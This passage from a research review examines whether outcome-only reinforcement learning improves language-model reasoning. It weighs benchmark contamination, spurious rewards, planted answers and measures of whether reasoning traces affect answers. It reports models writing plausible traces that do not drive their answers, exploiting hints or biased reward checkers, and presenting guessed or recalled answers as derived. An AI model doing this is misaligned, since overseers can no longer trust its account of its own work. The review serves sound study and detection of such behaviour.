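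Over 150 steps of training with wrong rewards, the Qwen model became better at predicting MATH-500 answers (their perplexity fell) but worse at predicting the text around them (the perplexity of the full text rose). In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's answer perplexity stayed high. Training can lower perplexity just by making a model more confident, but that should have lowered Qwen's answer perplexity on LiveMathBench too, at least on problems it could solve.

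The researchers then used patching. They ran the original model, replaced its internal activity with the trained model's at one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Activity from the feed-forward blocks, which other research links to stored facts, restored more accuracy than activity from the attention blocks. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and fell abruptly at layer 21.

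*Spurious Rewards Paradox* interprets layers 18 to 20 as triggering a memorised answer, and layers from 21 onwards as having adapted to pass that signal on. On this interpretation, the later layers of the trained model represent information in a form that the original model can't use. Patching alone doesn't show where the trigger starts, because recovery was also high in earlier layers. Two other measurements point to layers 18 to 20. Internal updates differ most between leaked questions and others in those layers, and a simple classifier separates the two groups best at layer 20.

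Llama showed almost no recovery, which the researchers take as a sign that the pattern depends on contamination. But Llama had gained little or nothing from spurious rewards, so there was hardly any improvement to recover. A more informative control would be a model that improved without having memorised the test.

### Removing and adjusting the trained layers

The researchers then restored the original feed-forward weights in part of the trained model. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions from two benchmarks.

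| Version | MATH-500 (%) | Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78 | 50 |
| After training on spurious rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Trained model with layers 18–20 restored | 86 | 72 |
| Trained model with layers 21–22 restored | 92 | 78 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva, so these layers matter for the gains. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored. Putting only the trained layers 18 to 22 into the original model did not reproduce the gain on Minerva, where the model solved 46% of the questions, slightly fewer than before.

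The original model's scores in the table are also odd, because it solved 78% of one set and half of the other, even though the researchers define these as questions it got wrong. A different prompt or sampling method could explain this. If so, the model could already answer many of the "leaked" questions under slightly different conditions. Minerva is also a doubtful example because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions in the partial-prompt test.

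In the steering test, the researchers selected ten neurons in a layer and made their activity stronger or weaker. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8% and strengthening them raised it by 4.4%. Steering had no consistent effect on the clean benchmark. The researchers chose the neurons partly for their association with the correct answer, so some effect in the right direction isn't surprising. But that choice should have helped on the clean benchmark too.

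A more selective version weakened neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flagged the question as leaked. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and none of the 100 from LiveMathBench. With the intervention, the model no longer answered 19 of the 128 correctly, and those 19 answers probably depended on this circuit. It still answered the other 109 correctly, either because it has other ways to recall the answers or because it wasn't recalling them.

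These experiments studied a model trained on spurious rewards, and the results don't carry over directly to training with correct rewards. A correct reward, unlike a random one, favours whichever method is more accurate on the training problems, so it could strengthen or weaken the same circuit.

### Format and existing skill

Several findings suggest that spurious rewards can work without any memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post on the same project, reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Random rewards had added 21.4 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the standard chat template lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restores the score it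 had without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the original model with a good prompt, which needs no further training. This requirement is sensible, and many of the spurious gains would look much smaller under it. The comparison doesn't rule out memorisation, though, because a better prompt could also help a model recall what it has memorised.

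Results on clean tasks support the skill explanation more strongly. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two general-purpose models on mathematics and on logic puzzles, including KOR-Bench, which is designed to measure reasoning apart from prior knowledge. They trained the models on separate problems and varied the reward. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | Before | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong reward |
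|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation puzzles | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual puzzles | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Logic puzzles | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation puzzles | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |

Neither model family could complete the text of any Operation question when given part of it, yet random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on these questions and also helped Llama. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on whether the model is already good at the task, which they measure by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. Both models score well on Operation puzzles and badly on Logic puzzles by this measure.

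This is hard to reconcile with the view that spurious rewards work only by making a model recall what it has memorised. It also fits Llama's failure on MATH-500, since Llama is comparatively weak on that benchmark. But a reward for format alone added 10.0 points to Qwen's Operation score, so part of the gain there probably came from better formatting. Correct rewards also did far better than spurious ones on most of these tasks, and were the only rewards that helped on the Logic puzzles.

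Chen, Li and colleagues offer a second counterexample, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. In a run without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score dropped. The smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. The researchers infer that random rewards help strong models and that contamination isn't the reason. But they also report that both the Llama base model and the stronger reasoning model show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out contamination.

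They also give a formula for the harm that random rewards do. If $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the correct ones lose an expected

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in summed reward, relative to the group average, compared with accurate rewards. With 16 rollouts the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so training should be steadier for a strong model. It is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, however, and the formula describes only a loss. Under random rewards the correct rollouts receive no advantage on average, so the formula can't explain why accuracy would rise.

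Memory and skill could both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorised many MATH-500 questions, but spurious rewards also help on some tasks where nobody has found memorisation. This dispute is part of a wider one over whether RLVR teaches models anything new, which *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) calls "still debated". *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving small steps until the model can chain them together.

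### Planting the test questions

Researchers can remove the uncertainty about what a model has seen by planting the questions themselves. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) did this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, using four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families with up to 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining two versions of each model on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they put five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a set of programming problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. The other version had no planted copies.

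The contaminated version did much better on the planted tests at first. After another 23 billion tokens of clean text, its advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers then trained both versions on the official training problems, which don't include the test questions. One group received SFT with full written solutions, and another received GRPO with correct rewards.

The advantage came back under both SFT and GRPO. It was above 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B. SFT restored more of it than GRPO did in every model except that one, the smallest. The models had kept some trace of the planted questions, and training on similar problems was enough to make that trace useful again.

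To check whether the contaminated models had only memorised the tests, Kocyigit and Yildirim also evaluated them on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of GSM8K problems, and HumanEval, another programming test. After SFT, the models had an advantage only on the planted tests, but after GRPO they also had a smaller one on the other tests. They suggest that GRPO turned part of the leaked material into more general ability, and did so more in larger models.

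The evidence for that difference is weak. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and by the researchers' method a gap between two models that score around 60% has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Most of the gaps are no larger than that, although their consistency across models makes chance alone a less likely explanation. The margin also doesn't include variation between training runs. GSM-Plus isn't fully independent of the planted questions, because a remembered solution to the original problem could help with an altered one.

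Prompt format could also have favoured SFT on the planted tests. The planted copies, the SFT examples and the final test all used the same wording before the solution, while GRPO used a different prompt with tags. Training on that shared wording may partly explain why SFT brought back more of the memory. GRPO also gave extra rewards for formatting and for giving a whole number, which together could exceed the 2 points for a correct answer.

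Still, this is the clearest evidence that correct rewards can revive a model's memory of specific questions, because the two versions of each model differed only in the planted text. The GRPO problems didn't include the planted ones, so the reward never directly reinforced a memorised answer. The effect might be larger when the same problems appear in both stages, as they did in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

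The results also affect when developers should check for contamination. A comparison just before SFT or GRPO would have found almost no advantage from the planted questions. Reinforcement learning can also make earlier contamination harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found this when GRPO followed SFT on leaked test questions.

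## Whether the answer still depends on the written reasoning

"Good reasoning" can mean that the written steps lead the model to its answer, or that the steps are correct. The steps in a post-hoc rationalisation can be correct even though they had no effect on the answer. Researchers test whether the steps affect the answer by cutting the written reasoning short or altering it, then checking whether the answer changes.

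### Measuring how much a trace matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this check into a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's answer when it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens of its trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

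$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Each distribution here has two outcomes, this answer or any other. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1. The next table gives four invented cases for a 20-token trace about the lettuce.

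| Probability of 7 as the trace grows | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.10 for 15 tokens, then 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 for 5 tokens, then 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 for 15 tokens, then 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 throughout | 0.00 |

We would expect the third case from a memorised answer. But CIR is also low when the model finds the answer in a few steps and then keeps writing, and it is zero when the trace never helps.

Yu and colleagues' other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. They delete the answer $y$ from the trace $t$, leaving $t'$, and ask another model (GPT-4o mini) to follow what remains, once with the question $q$ and once without it:

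$$\text{SR}(q,t)=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(t')=\hat y(q,t')\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the other model's answer, and the bracket counts as 1 when its two answers match and as 0 when they differ. From "8 + 6 = 14, 14 / 2 =" it could get 7 either way. From "add the two amounts and divide by the price" it could get 7 only with the question, so SR would be 0.

SR doesn't measure whether the model used its trace. A model that recalls 7 and then writes a clear derivation gets an SR of 1 and a CIR near 0. SR doesn't measure correctness either, since the other model may reach the same wrong answer both times.

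### Forty generated tasks

Yu and colleagues applied GRPO with outcome-only rewards to three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B. These models had ordinary instruction tuning, and the experiment added no answer-only fine-tuning before GRPO. The 40 tasks, each with 20,000 training problems, came from ReasoningGym, a library of programs that generate new puzzles on demand and check the answers (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, *REASONING GYM*, 2025).

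Training improved accuracy, but for Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Changes in accuracy correlated moderately with changes in SR (a rank correlation of 0.57) but not clearly with changes in CIR (0.17, which could be chance). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The results differed a lot by task. The next table compares a run on the hardest level of MATH with eight puzzle tasks that Yu and colleagues chose for their very low scores. The puzzle figures are approximate.

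| Task | Accuracy | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 0.11 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.23 → 0.42 |
| Eight puzzle tasks together | levels off at 0.3 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.20 → below 0.10 |

On MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points and both measures also rose, so 50 points isn't a firm threshold. CIR also rose on countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, and on a task about powers. Yu and colleagues describe a geometry task as another success for Qwen2.5-3B, but according to their appendix, both measures fell for that model on this task.

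The eight puzzle tasks include rotating and editing grids of numbers, counting binary digits, small sudoku-like puzzles, and Go problems. On the 4 × 4 sudoku, a trained model's trace contained only the rules and a statement that it would deduce the missing numbers. On another number puzzle, Llama's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

The researchers tested whether the written steps helped by repeating the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly finished about 5 points ahead on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, the models that wrote out steps finished 18 points ahead. Together, CIR and SR are therefore a fairly good indicator of where written steps are useful.

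Memorised answers probably didn't cause most of the low scores, because the problems were new. The smallest puzzles may be an exception, since there are only 288 completed 4 × 4 sudoku grids and a model could learn them all. But a model that edits an unfamiliar grid correctly without using its trace must be computing the answer silently or relying on a surface cue. Outcome-only reinforcement learning can therefore produce traces that don't affect the answer even when the model has memorised nothing, so a low CIR alone isn't evidence of recall.

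Tasks with a low CIR before training tended to have a low CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for SR (0.62). The odds calculation predicts a similar pattern, since the reward can only reinforce methods that the model already samples. If answer-only fine-tuning lowers CIR at the start, outcome-only reinforcement learning may well leave it low, though Yu and colleagues didn't test that sequence.

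### Planting a wrong answer

When a memorised answer is correct, it is hard to recognise because reasoning would lead to the same answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, avoid this problem by using answer-only fine-tuning to plant wrong answers. They took questions that a model answered correctly and trained it to give the wrong answer it had ranked as most likely. If the model still gave that answer after writing a reasoning trace, they counted the answer as retrieved from memory.

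They also tested the influence of the trace by adding a misleading cue, such as a claim that a reliable expert prefers option B, to a model's own reasoning and letting the model continue. Finally, they combined the cue with the planted answer. The table shows the percentage of 400 open questions on which each intervention succeeded. The wrong answers came from another model.

| Model | Planted answer only | Cue only | Both, same wrong answer | Both, different answers: followed the cue | Both, different answers: followed the planted answer |
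|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.5 | 35.2 | 43.1 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

Both memory and the text in the trace can change the answer, but memory had much less effect when the model could reason first. When models had to answer multiple-choice questions immediately, they gave the planted wrong answer at least 87.5% of the time in every subject. On the open questions, where they wrote a trace, they gave it at most 32% of the time. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that written reasoning usually overrides a memorised wrong answer.

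When a memorised answer is correct, sound reasoning leads to the same answer, so it doesn't steer the model away from it. These results show what happens when memory and reasoning conflict, so they can't show how often a model relies on memory when the two agree.

Wang and colleagues also made the model answer after each step of the trace. In some cases, the planted answer was much more likely than the correct one at first, but the gap narrowed until the correct answer became more likely. In others, the planted answer remained more likely throughout. Reasoning can therefore override an answer that is available early, so the early answers that Lin and colleagues found with the logit lens don't establish where their model's final answers came from.

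Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by changing the activity of a small set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. When R1-Llama-8B had given a planted answer, replacing these heads' activity with activity from the original model restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The researchers conclude that these heads control whether the model uses reasoning or retrieval. But the heads might just carry the chosen answer, in which case replacing their activity would change the output whether the model had reasoned its way to the answer or retrieved it.

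Some traces contained arguments for the planted answer. R1-Qwen-7B originally answered, correctly, that the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. After fine-tuning planted a different option, the model wrote a trace supporting the space between the two mitochondrial membranes. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation. Fine-tuning may instead have changed what the model wrote about the Krebs cycle, and the final answer then followed from that text. Cutting the trace short would help distinguish the two explanations.

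### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

In Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, planted answers and misleading cues affected models least in mathematics and logic, and affected larger models less than smaller ones. Both had more effect on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by SFT on its reasoning traces than on the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, which the researchers classify as trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models also wrote more traces that supported the planted answers.

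The comparison between model families is weak evidence about training methods because the families also differ in many other ways. In addition, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the 8B and 14B models as distilled from larger Qwen models.

A better comparison starts both training methods from the same model. Wang and colleagues trained two distilled models further on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions, using either answer-only fine-tuning or GRPO. They then planted one wrong answer and added a cue for a different one. The table gives percentages, and accuracy is for normal questions from the training subject.

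| Model and further training | Followed the cue | Followed the planted answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, none | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B, answer-only | 39.2 | 31.1 | 78.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B, GRPO | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, none | 76.2 | 5.9 | 76.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, answer-only | 73.5 | 7.3 | 75.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 35.6 | 23.1 | 93.2 |

GRPO reduced the influence of both the cue and the planted answer in the Llama model. In the Qwen model, it halved the influence of the cue but almost quadrupled that of the planted answer. Part of this increase occurs because a model that follows the cue less often has more chances to give the planted answer. Among cases where the model ignored the cue, the share with the planted answer fell from 61% to 35% for Llama and rose from 25% to 36% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning makes reasoning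 dominant therefore holds clearly only for Qwen.

Resistance to the cue is also ambiguous. It could reflect confidence in the original reasoning, as Wang and colleagues interpret it, or the model could have had its answer before it started writing. Each method started from the original distilled model, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO does after answer-only fine-tuning.

### Detecting an answer that comes too early

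If a model settles on its answer before doing the work, its confidence should be high from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a detector on this idea. They define shortcut reasoning as exploiting a hint or loophole to reach an answer while still writing a plausible trace. In practice, a response counts as shortcut reasoning if it passes with the hint or loophole in place and fails without it. They tested three settings:

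- **Explicit hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular value, which is the correct one.
- **Implicit hint:** the model goes through reinforcement learning on maths questions whose index numbers are their answers, or on coding questions with the solution placed at the start of the prompt.
- **Reward bias:** the checker also accepts any maths answer divisible by 5, or any coding answer containing a 2.

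The detector stops the trace after each step and makes the model begin its answer. It then measures how concentrated the probabilities for the next token are:

$$C=\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

$C$ is the negative of entropy, so values closer to zero mean more confidence. With natural logarithms, a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a $C$ of −2.30. One that gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 8 a probability of 0.05 has a $C$ of −0.20. The response's score, which can be calculated without the correct answer, is the area under the curve of $C$ over the whole trace. It is high when the model is confident early.

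The table shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and model | Explicit hint | Implicit hint | Reward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.928 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.800 | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.827 | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
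| Code, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.684 | 0.688 | 0.730 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give 0.904 for Qwen2.5-3B with reward bias in maths. The detector worked well in maths when the model had learned the shortcut through reinforcement learning, and less well in code, where answers are longer. It also did better than GPT-4o did when judging the written reasoning, with F1 scores in maths of 0.73 to 0.95 against GPT-4o's 0.59 to 0.66.

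Differences in question difficulty probably don't explain the detector's success with hints. The shortcut responses came from questions the model failed without the hint, and the faithful ones from questions it could answer unaided. Difficulty alone should have made the model more confident early on in the faithful responses, but the detector measured higher early confidence in the shortcut responses.

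The detector could still raise false alarms on easy questions. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths questions, so their results don't show how it handles questions like the lettuce problem, where a capable model may be able to answer 7 before it writes anything. They also didn't test memorised answers. Their way of labelling shortcuts wouldn't work there, because it relies on deleting a hint from the prompt and a memorised answer isn't in the prompt.

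### Removing the trace and changing the numbers

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a test for memorised answers that removes the entire reasoning trace. For an open model, they start the response with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model has to answer immediately. For a closed model, they add an instruction to give only the answer. They then measure how often the immediate answer is correct, how often it matches the model's answer after reasoning, and how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

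A model that immediately gives the correct answer may have computed it without writing out the steps, so Lan and colleagues make a second version of each question. They replace the numbers with others of similar size and reword the story, but keep the steps needed to solve it. For example, the question about Julie's lettuce could become one in which Tom spends 10 dollars on apples and 8 dollars on pears, both at 3 dollars a kilo, so that he buys 6 kilos in total.

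Suppose a model immediately answers 45% of the original questions correctly, but only 20% of the altered ones. The 20% is an estimate of what it can do by silent computation and guessing, and the 25-point gap is an estimate of what familiarity adds. The same comparison would help interpret Sin and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.5 27B answered 46.7% of GSM8K questions directly.

Lan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between contaminated and clean questions widened sharply as they removed more of the trace. With the full trace, the model could also solve many of the clean questions, which hid the advantage it got from memorizing the contaminated ones. They report that the test detects contamination even when the training data contained only reworded versions of the benchmark.

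Word-for-word tests are much less reliable in that case. When Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each GSM8K question and sampled 16 completions, it answered 39.8% of the originals correctly, but only 17.6% of reworded versions. Failing to complete a question word for word, as in the partial-prompt tests of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answer.

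The altered questions need to be as hard to compute silently as the originals, and using numbers of a similar size doesn't guarantee this. For example, dividing 14 by 2 is easier than dividing 17 by 3. Lan and colleagues had people check the quality of the altered set, but even small differences in the arithmetic could matter when the model can't write out its steps. The test also estimates contamination for a whole benchmark, so it can't identify which individual answers came from memory. And a model that can recall an answer when forced to respond at once may still work it out when allowed to reason, as most of Wang and colleagues' models did on most questions.

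### Separating memory from silent computation

Early answers are common in ordinary reasoning, partly because models often keep writing after they have solved the problem. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the last segment of each trace removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Cutting 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. Such traces would have a fairly low CIR even if the model had worked out every answer in its opening steps.

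The later text isn't always redundant, though, because an answer that looks settled may still change. *CALM* (2026) stopped a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on olympiad problems as soon as its trial answers agreed with each other. The model scored 46.0%, compared with 56.4% when it could finish.

The point in a trace at which the model can first answer correctly helps show how it got the answer. A correct answer after a few useful steps suggests quick reasoning, while one given before any steps could come from memory, a guess or computation the model doesn't write down. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) looks for the shortest opening part of a trace from which the model can give the correct answer, then repeats the search with GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini also succeeds from the same opening, the opening probably contains enough of the solution, or the problem is easy. If only the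 original model succeeds, it is more likely to be relying on memory, although it might just be better at that kind of problem.

The next table shows what memory and silent computation would each predict under the main controls.

| Control | If the model relies on memory | If it computes silently | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers | Immediate answers mostly fail | They mostly stay correct | Lan and colleagues, combined with rewording |
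| Only reword the question | They fail if the memory depends on exact wording | They stay correct | Wang and colleagues, for planted answers |
| Use newly generated problems | The model has no answer to recall | Immediate answers can be correct | Yu and colleagues |
| Plant a wrong answer | The model gives the planted answer | It gives the correct answer | Wang and colleagues |

Changing the numbers is the most useful control for ordinary memorised answers. Rewording alone can't separate the two explanations if the model remembers the meaning of the question. Wang and colleagues' rewording check is also unreliable because its figures exactly match those for the original questions in all eleven subject areas, which suggests a copying error. Newly generated problems show what a model can do without memory, but the model may still use memory on familiar problems.

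Lin and colleagues used none of these controls in their internal tests. They relied on the difficulty of their problems to make silent computation unlikely, but the doubts about how they selected hard problems weaken that argument. Changing the numbers in their mathematics problems would be fairly simple, but many of their medical questions would need a different change. In the whooping-cough question, for example, new symptoms and laboratory findings could point to another bacterium, making a different culture medium correct. A model that still chose Regan-Lowe would probably be recalling the original question.

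## Whether the written reasoning is still sound

A trace for the lettuce problem could read "8 + 6 = 14, 14 / 2 = 7" or "8 − 6 = 2, 2 + 5 = 7". Both end in 7 and receive the full outcome reward, but only the first is a sound solution. Outcome-only reinforcement learning has made traces less sound in some experiments and sounder in others. The effect seems to depend mainly on how often flawed reasoning still leads to the right answer.

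### Similar accuracy, different rates of faulty reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For process feedback, they used SFT on the human solutions. For outcome feedback, they started from a model with five worked examples in its prompt, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, and fine-tuned on those that reached the right number. This is the STaR method from the parity experiments, and they also applied it to the SFT model.

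For each model, human annotators then checked every step of its reasoning on 200 test problems it had answered correctly. The trace error is the share of these problems with at least one wrong step in the reasoning.

| Training | Wrong final answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning from the prompted model | 23.5 | 19.8 |
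| SFT, then outcome-only reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 12.1 |

The SFT and outcome-trained models were about equally accurate, but the outcome-trained model produced more faulty traces. The exact error rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If we count only errors that both annotators found, the rates are 4.8% for SFT and 7.9% for outcome training. If we count errors that either annotator found, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. Some errors were slips of language. In a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, the model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day".

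When reinforcement learning followed SFT, trace error (the share of correct answers with faulty traces) rose by 0.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The SFT model answered 77.7% of problems correctly, and 88.6% of those answers had sound traces, so about 68.8% of all problems had both a correct answer and a sound trace. That share rose to about 70.1% after reinforcement learning, while the share with a correct answer and a faulty trace rose from 8.9% to 9.7%.

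In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They find that RLVR raises the rate of such successes. Trace error could also rise, because a model that solves more problems can produce both more sound solutions and more correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

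### Jumps to the correct answer

On hard problems, a model can find correct answers much more often than sound solutions. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward and PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but produced a sound solution on only 26.7%.

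Four annotators helped sort the flawed solutions with correct answers, drawn from four benchmarks, into six types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by $x$, for example, without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | The model checks a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
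| Miracle Steps | The correct result appears without a valid derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes a convenient case, such as an equilateral triangle | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | A mistake has no effect on the answer | 15 |

In one solution with a Miracle Step, the model is asked which pairs of functions satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it, checks it for $n=1$, and declares it the only solution. The model may have recalled this answer, but it could also have guessed it, since these are about the simplest functions to try next.

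To test whether the model was recalling answers, Mang and colleagues made it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other types. If they ran this test on the 21 hand-labelled cases, the difference is only about four problems.

They consider memorisation from pretraining a significant contributor, though they acknowledge the link is only correlational. Blind guessing can't explain the result, since 64 different guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. But some of the candidate lists look like educated guesses. One question asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 meet a condition. The model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. The correct answer, 809, is two fifths of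 2024, rounded down, and 807, 808 and 810 were also on the list. Another question involves a triangle whose circumscribed circle has a radius of 13. Of the 13 candidates the paper lists, 12 are multiples of 13, including the correct answer, 468.

A model that had memorised these answers would probably not need so many variations on the numbers in the question. The model may instead have a rough idea of what the answer should look like, try possibilities, and present one as if it had derived it. Outcome-only training rewards a correct answer found this way as much as a recalled one.

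Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models from 2025 on 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions prone to lucky answers. Their main comparisons don't include the 4B model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them whether the outcome reward made Miracle Steps more common.

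### Chess moves with missing evaluations

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning traces before and after outcome-only reinforcement learning. They used chess because a program can check many of the claims in a trace. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 traces built from the analysis of Stockfish, a chess engine. Each trace lists several candidate moves and gives, for each one, whether it captures a piece or gives check, a predicted continuation, and an estimated chance of winning. The trace ends with the move that has the best estimate. They then trained the models with GRPO on positions from a separate puzzle collection, with a reward for the strength of the chosen move and for format.

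The next table compares the models after SFT with the same models after GRPO, on puzzles held back for testing.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best move (%) | 21.2 → 53.4 | 21.5 → 54.1 |
| Average error in win rates (percentage points) | 31.0 → 45.2 | 34.6 → 73.2 |
| Chose the move with the highest stated win rate (%) | 96.1 → 72.1 | 97.8 → 31.2 |
| Described captures correctly (%) | 39.9 → 21.5 | 46.3 → 12.0 |
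| Described checks correctly (%) | 65.1 → 93.6 | 67.7 → 44.1 |

Both models chose much better moves, but most measures of their reasoning got worse. For the Llama model, its win-rate error rose by 112%, and the share of final choices that matched its own estimates fell by 68% (the paper's abstract gives 69%). Memorised answers are an unlikely cause, because SFT used worked traces from a different collection and the test positions were new.

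The decline in win rates is hard to interpret, however, because the scoring program records an error of 100 percentage points whenever a model leaves out a required win rate. If GRPO had removed 59% of the Llama model's win rates and left the rest as accurate as before, the average error would have risen from 34.6 to 73.2. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the error reached 100 points and the agreement between estimates and choices fell to zero, as they would if the model had stopped giving win rates altogether. Kim and colleagues confirm that their outcome-trained models often omitted these estimates or gave nearly the same one for every move.

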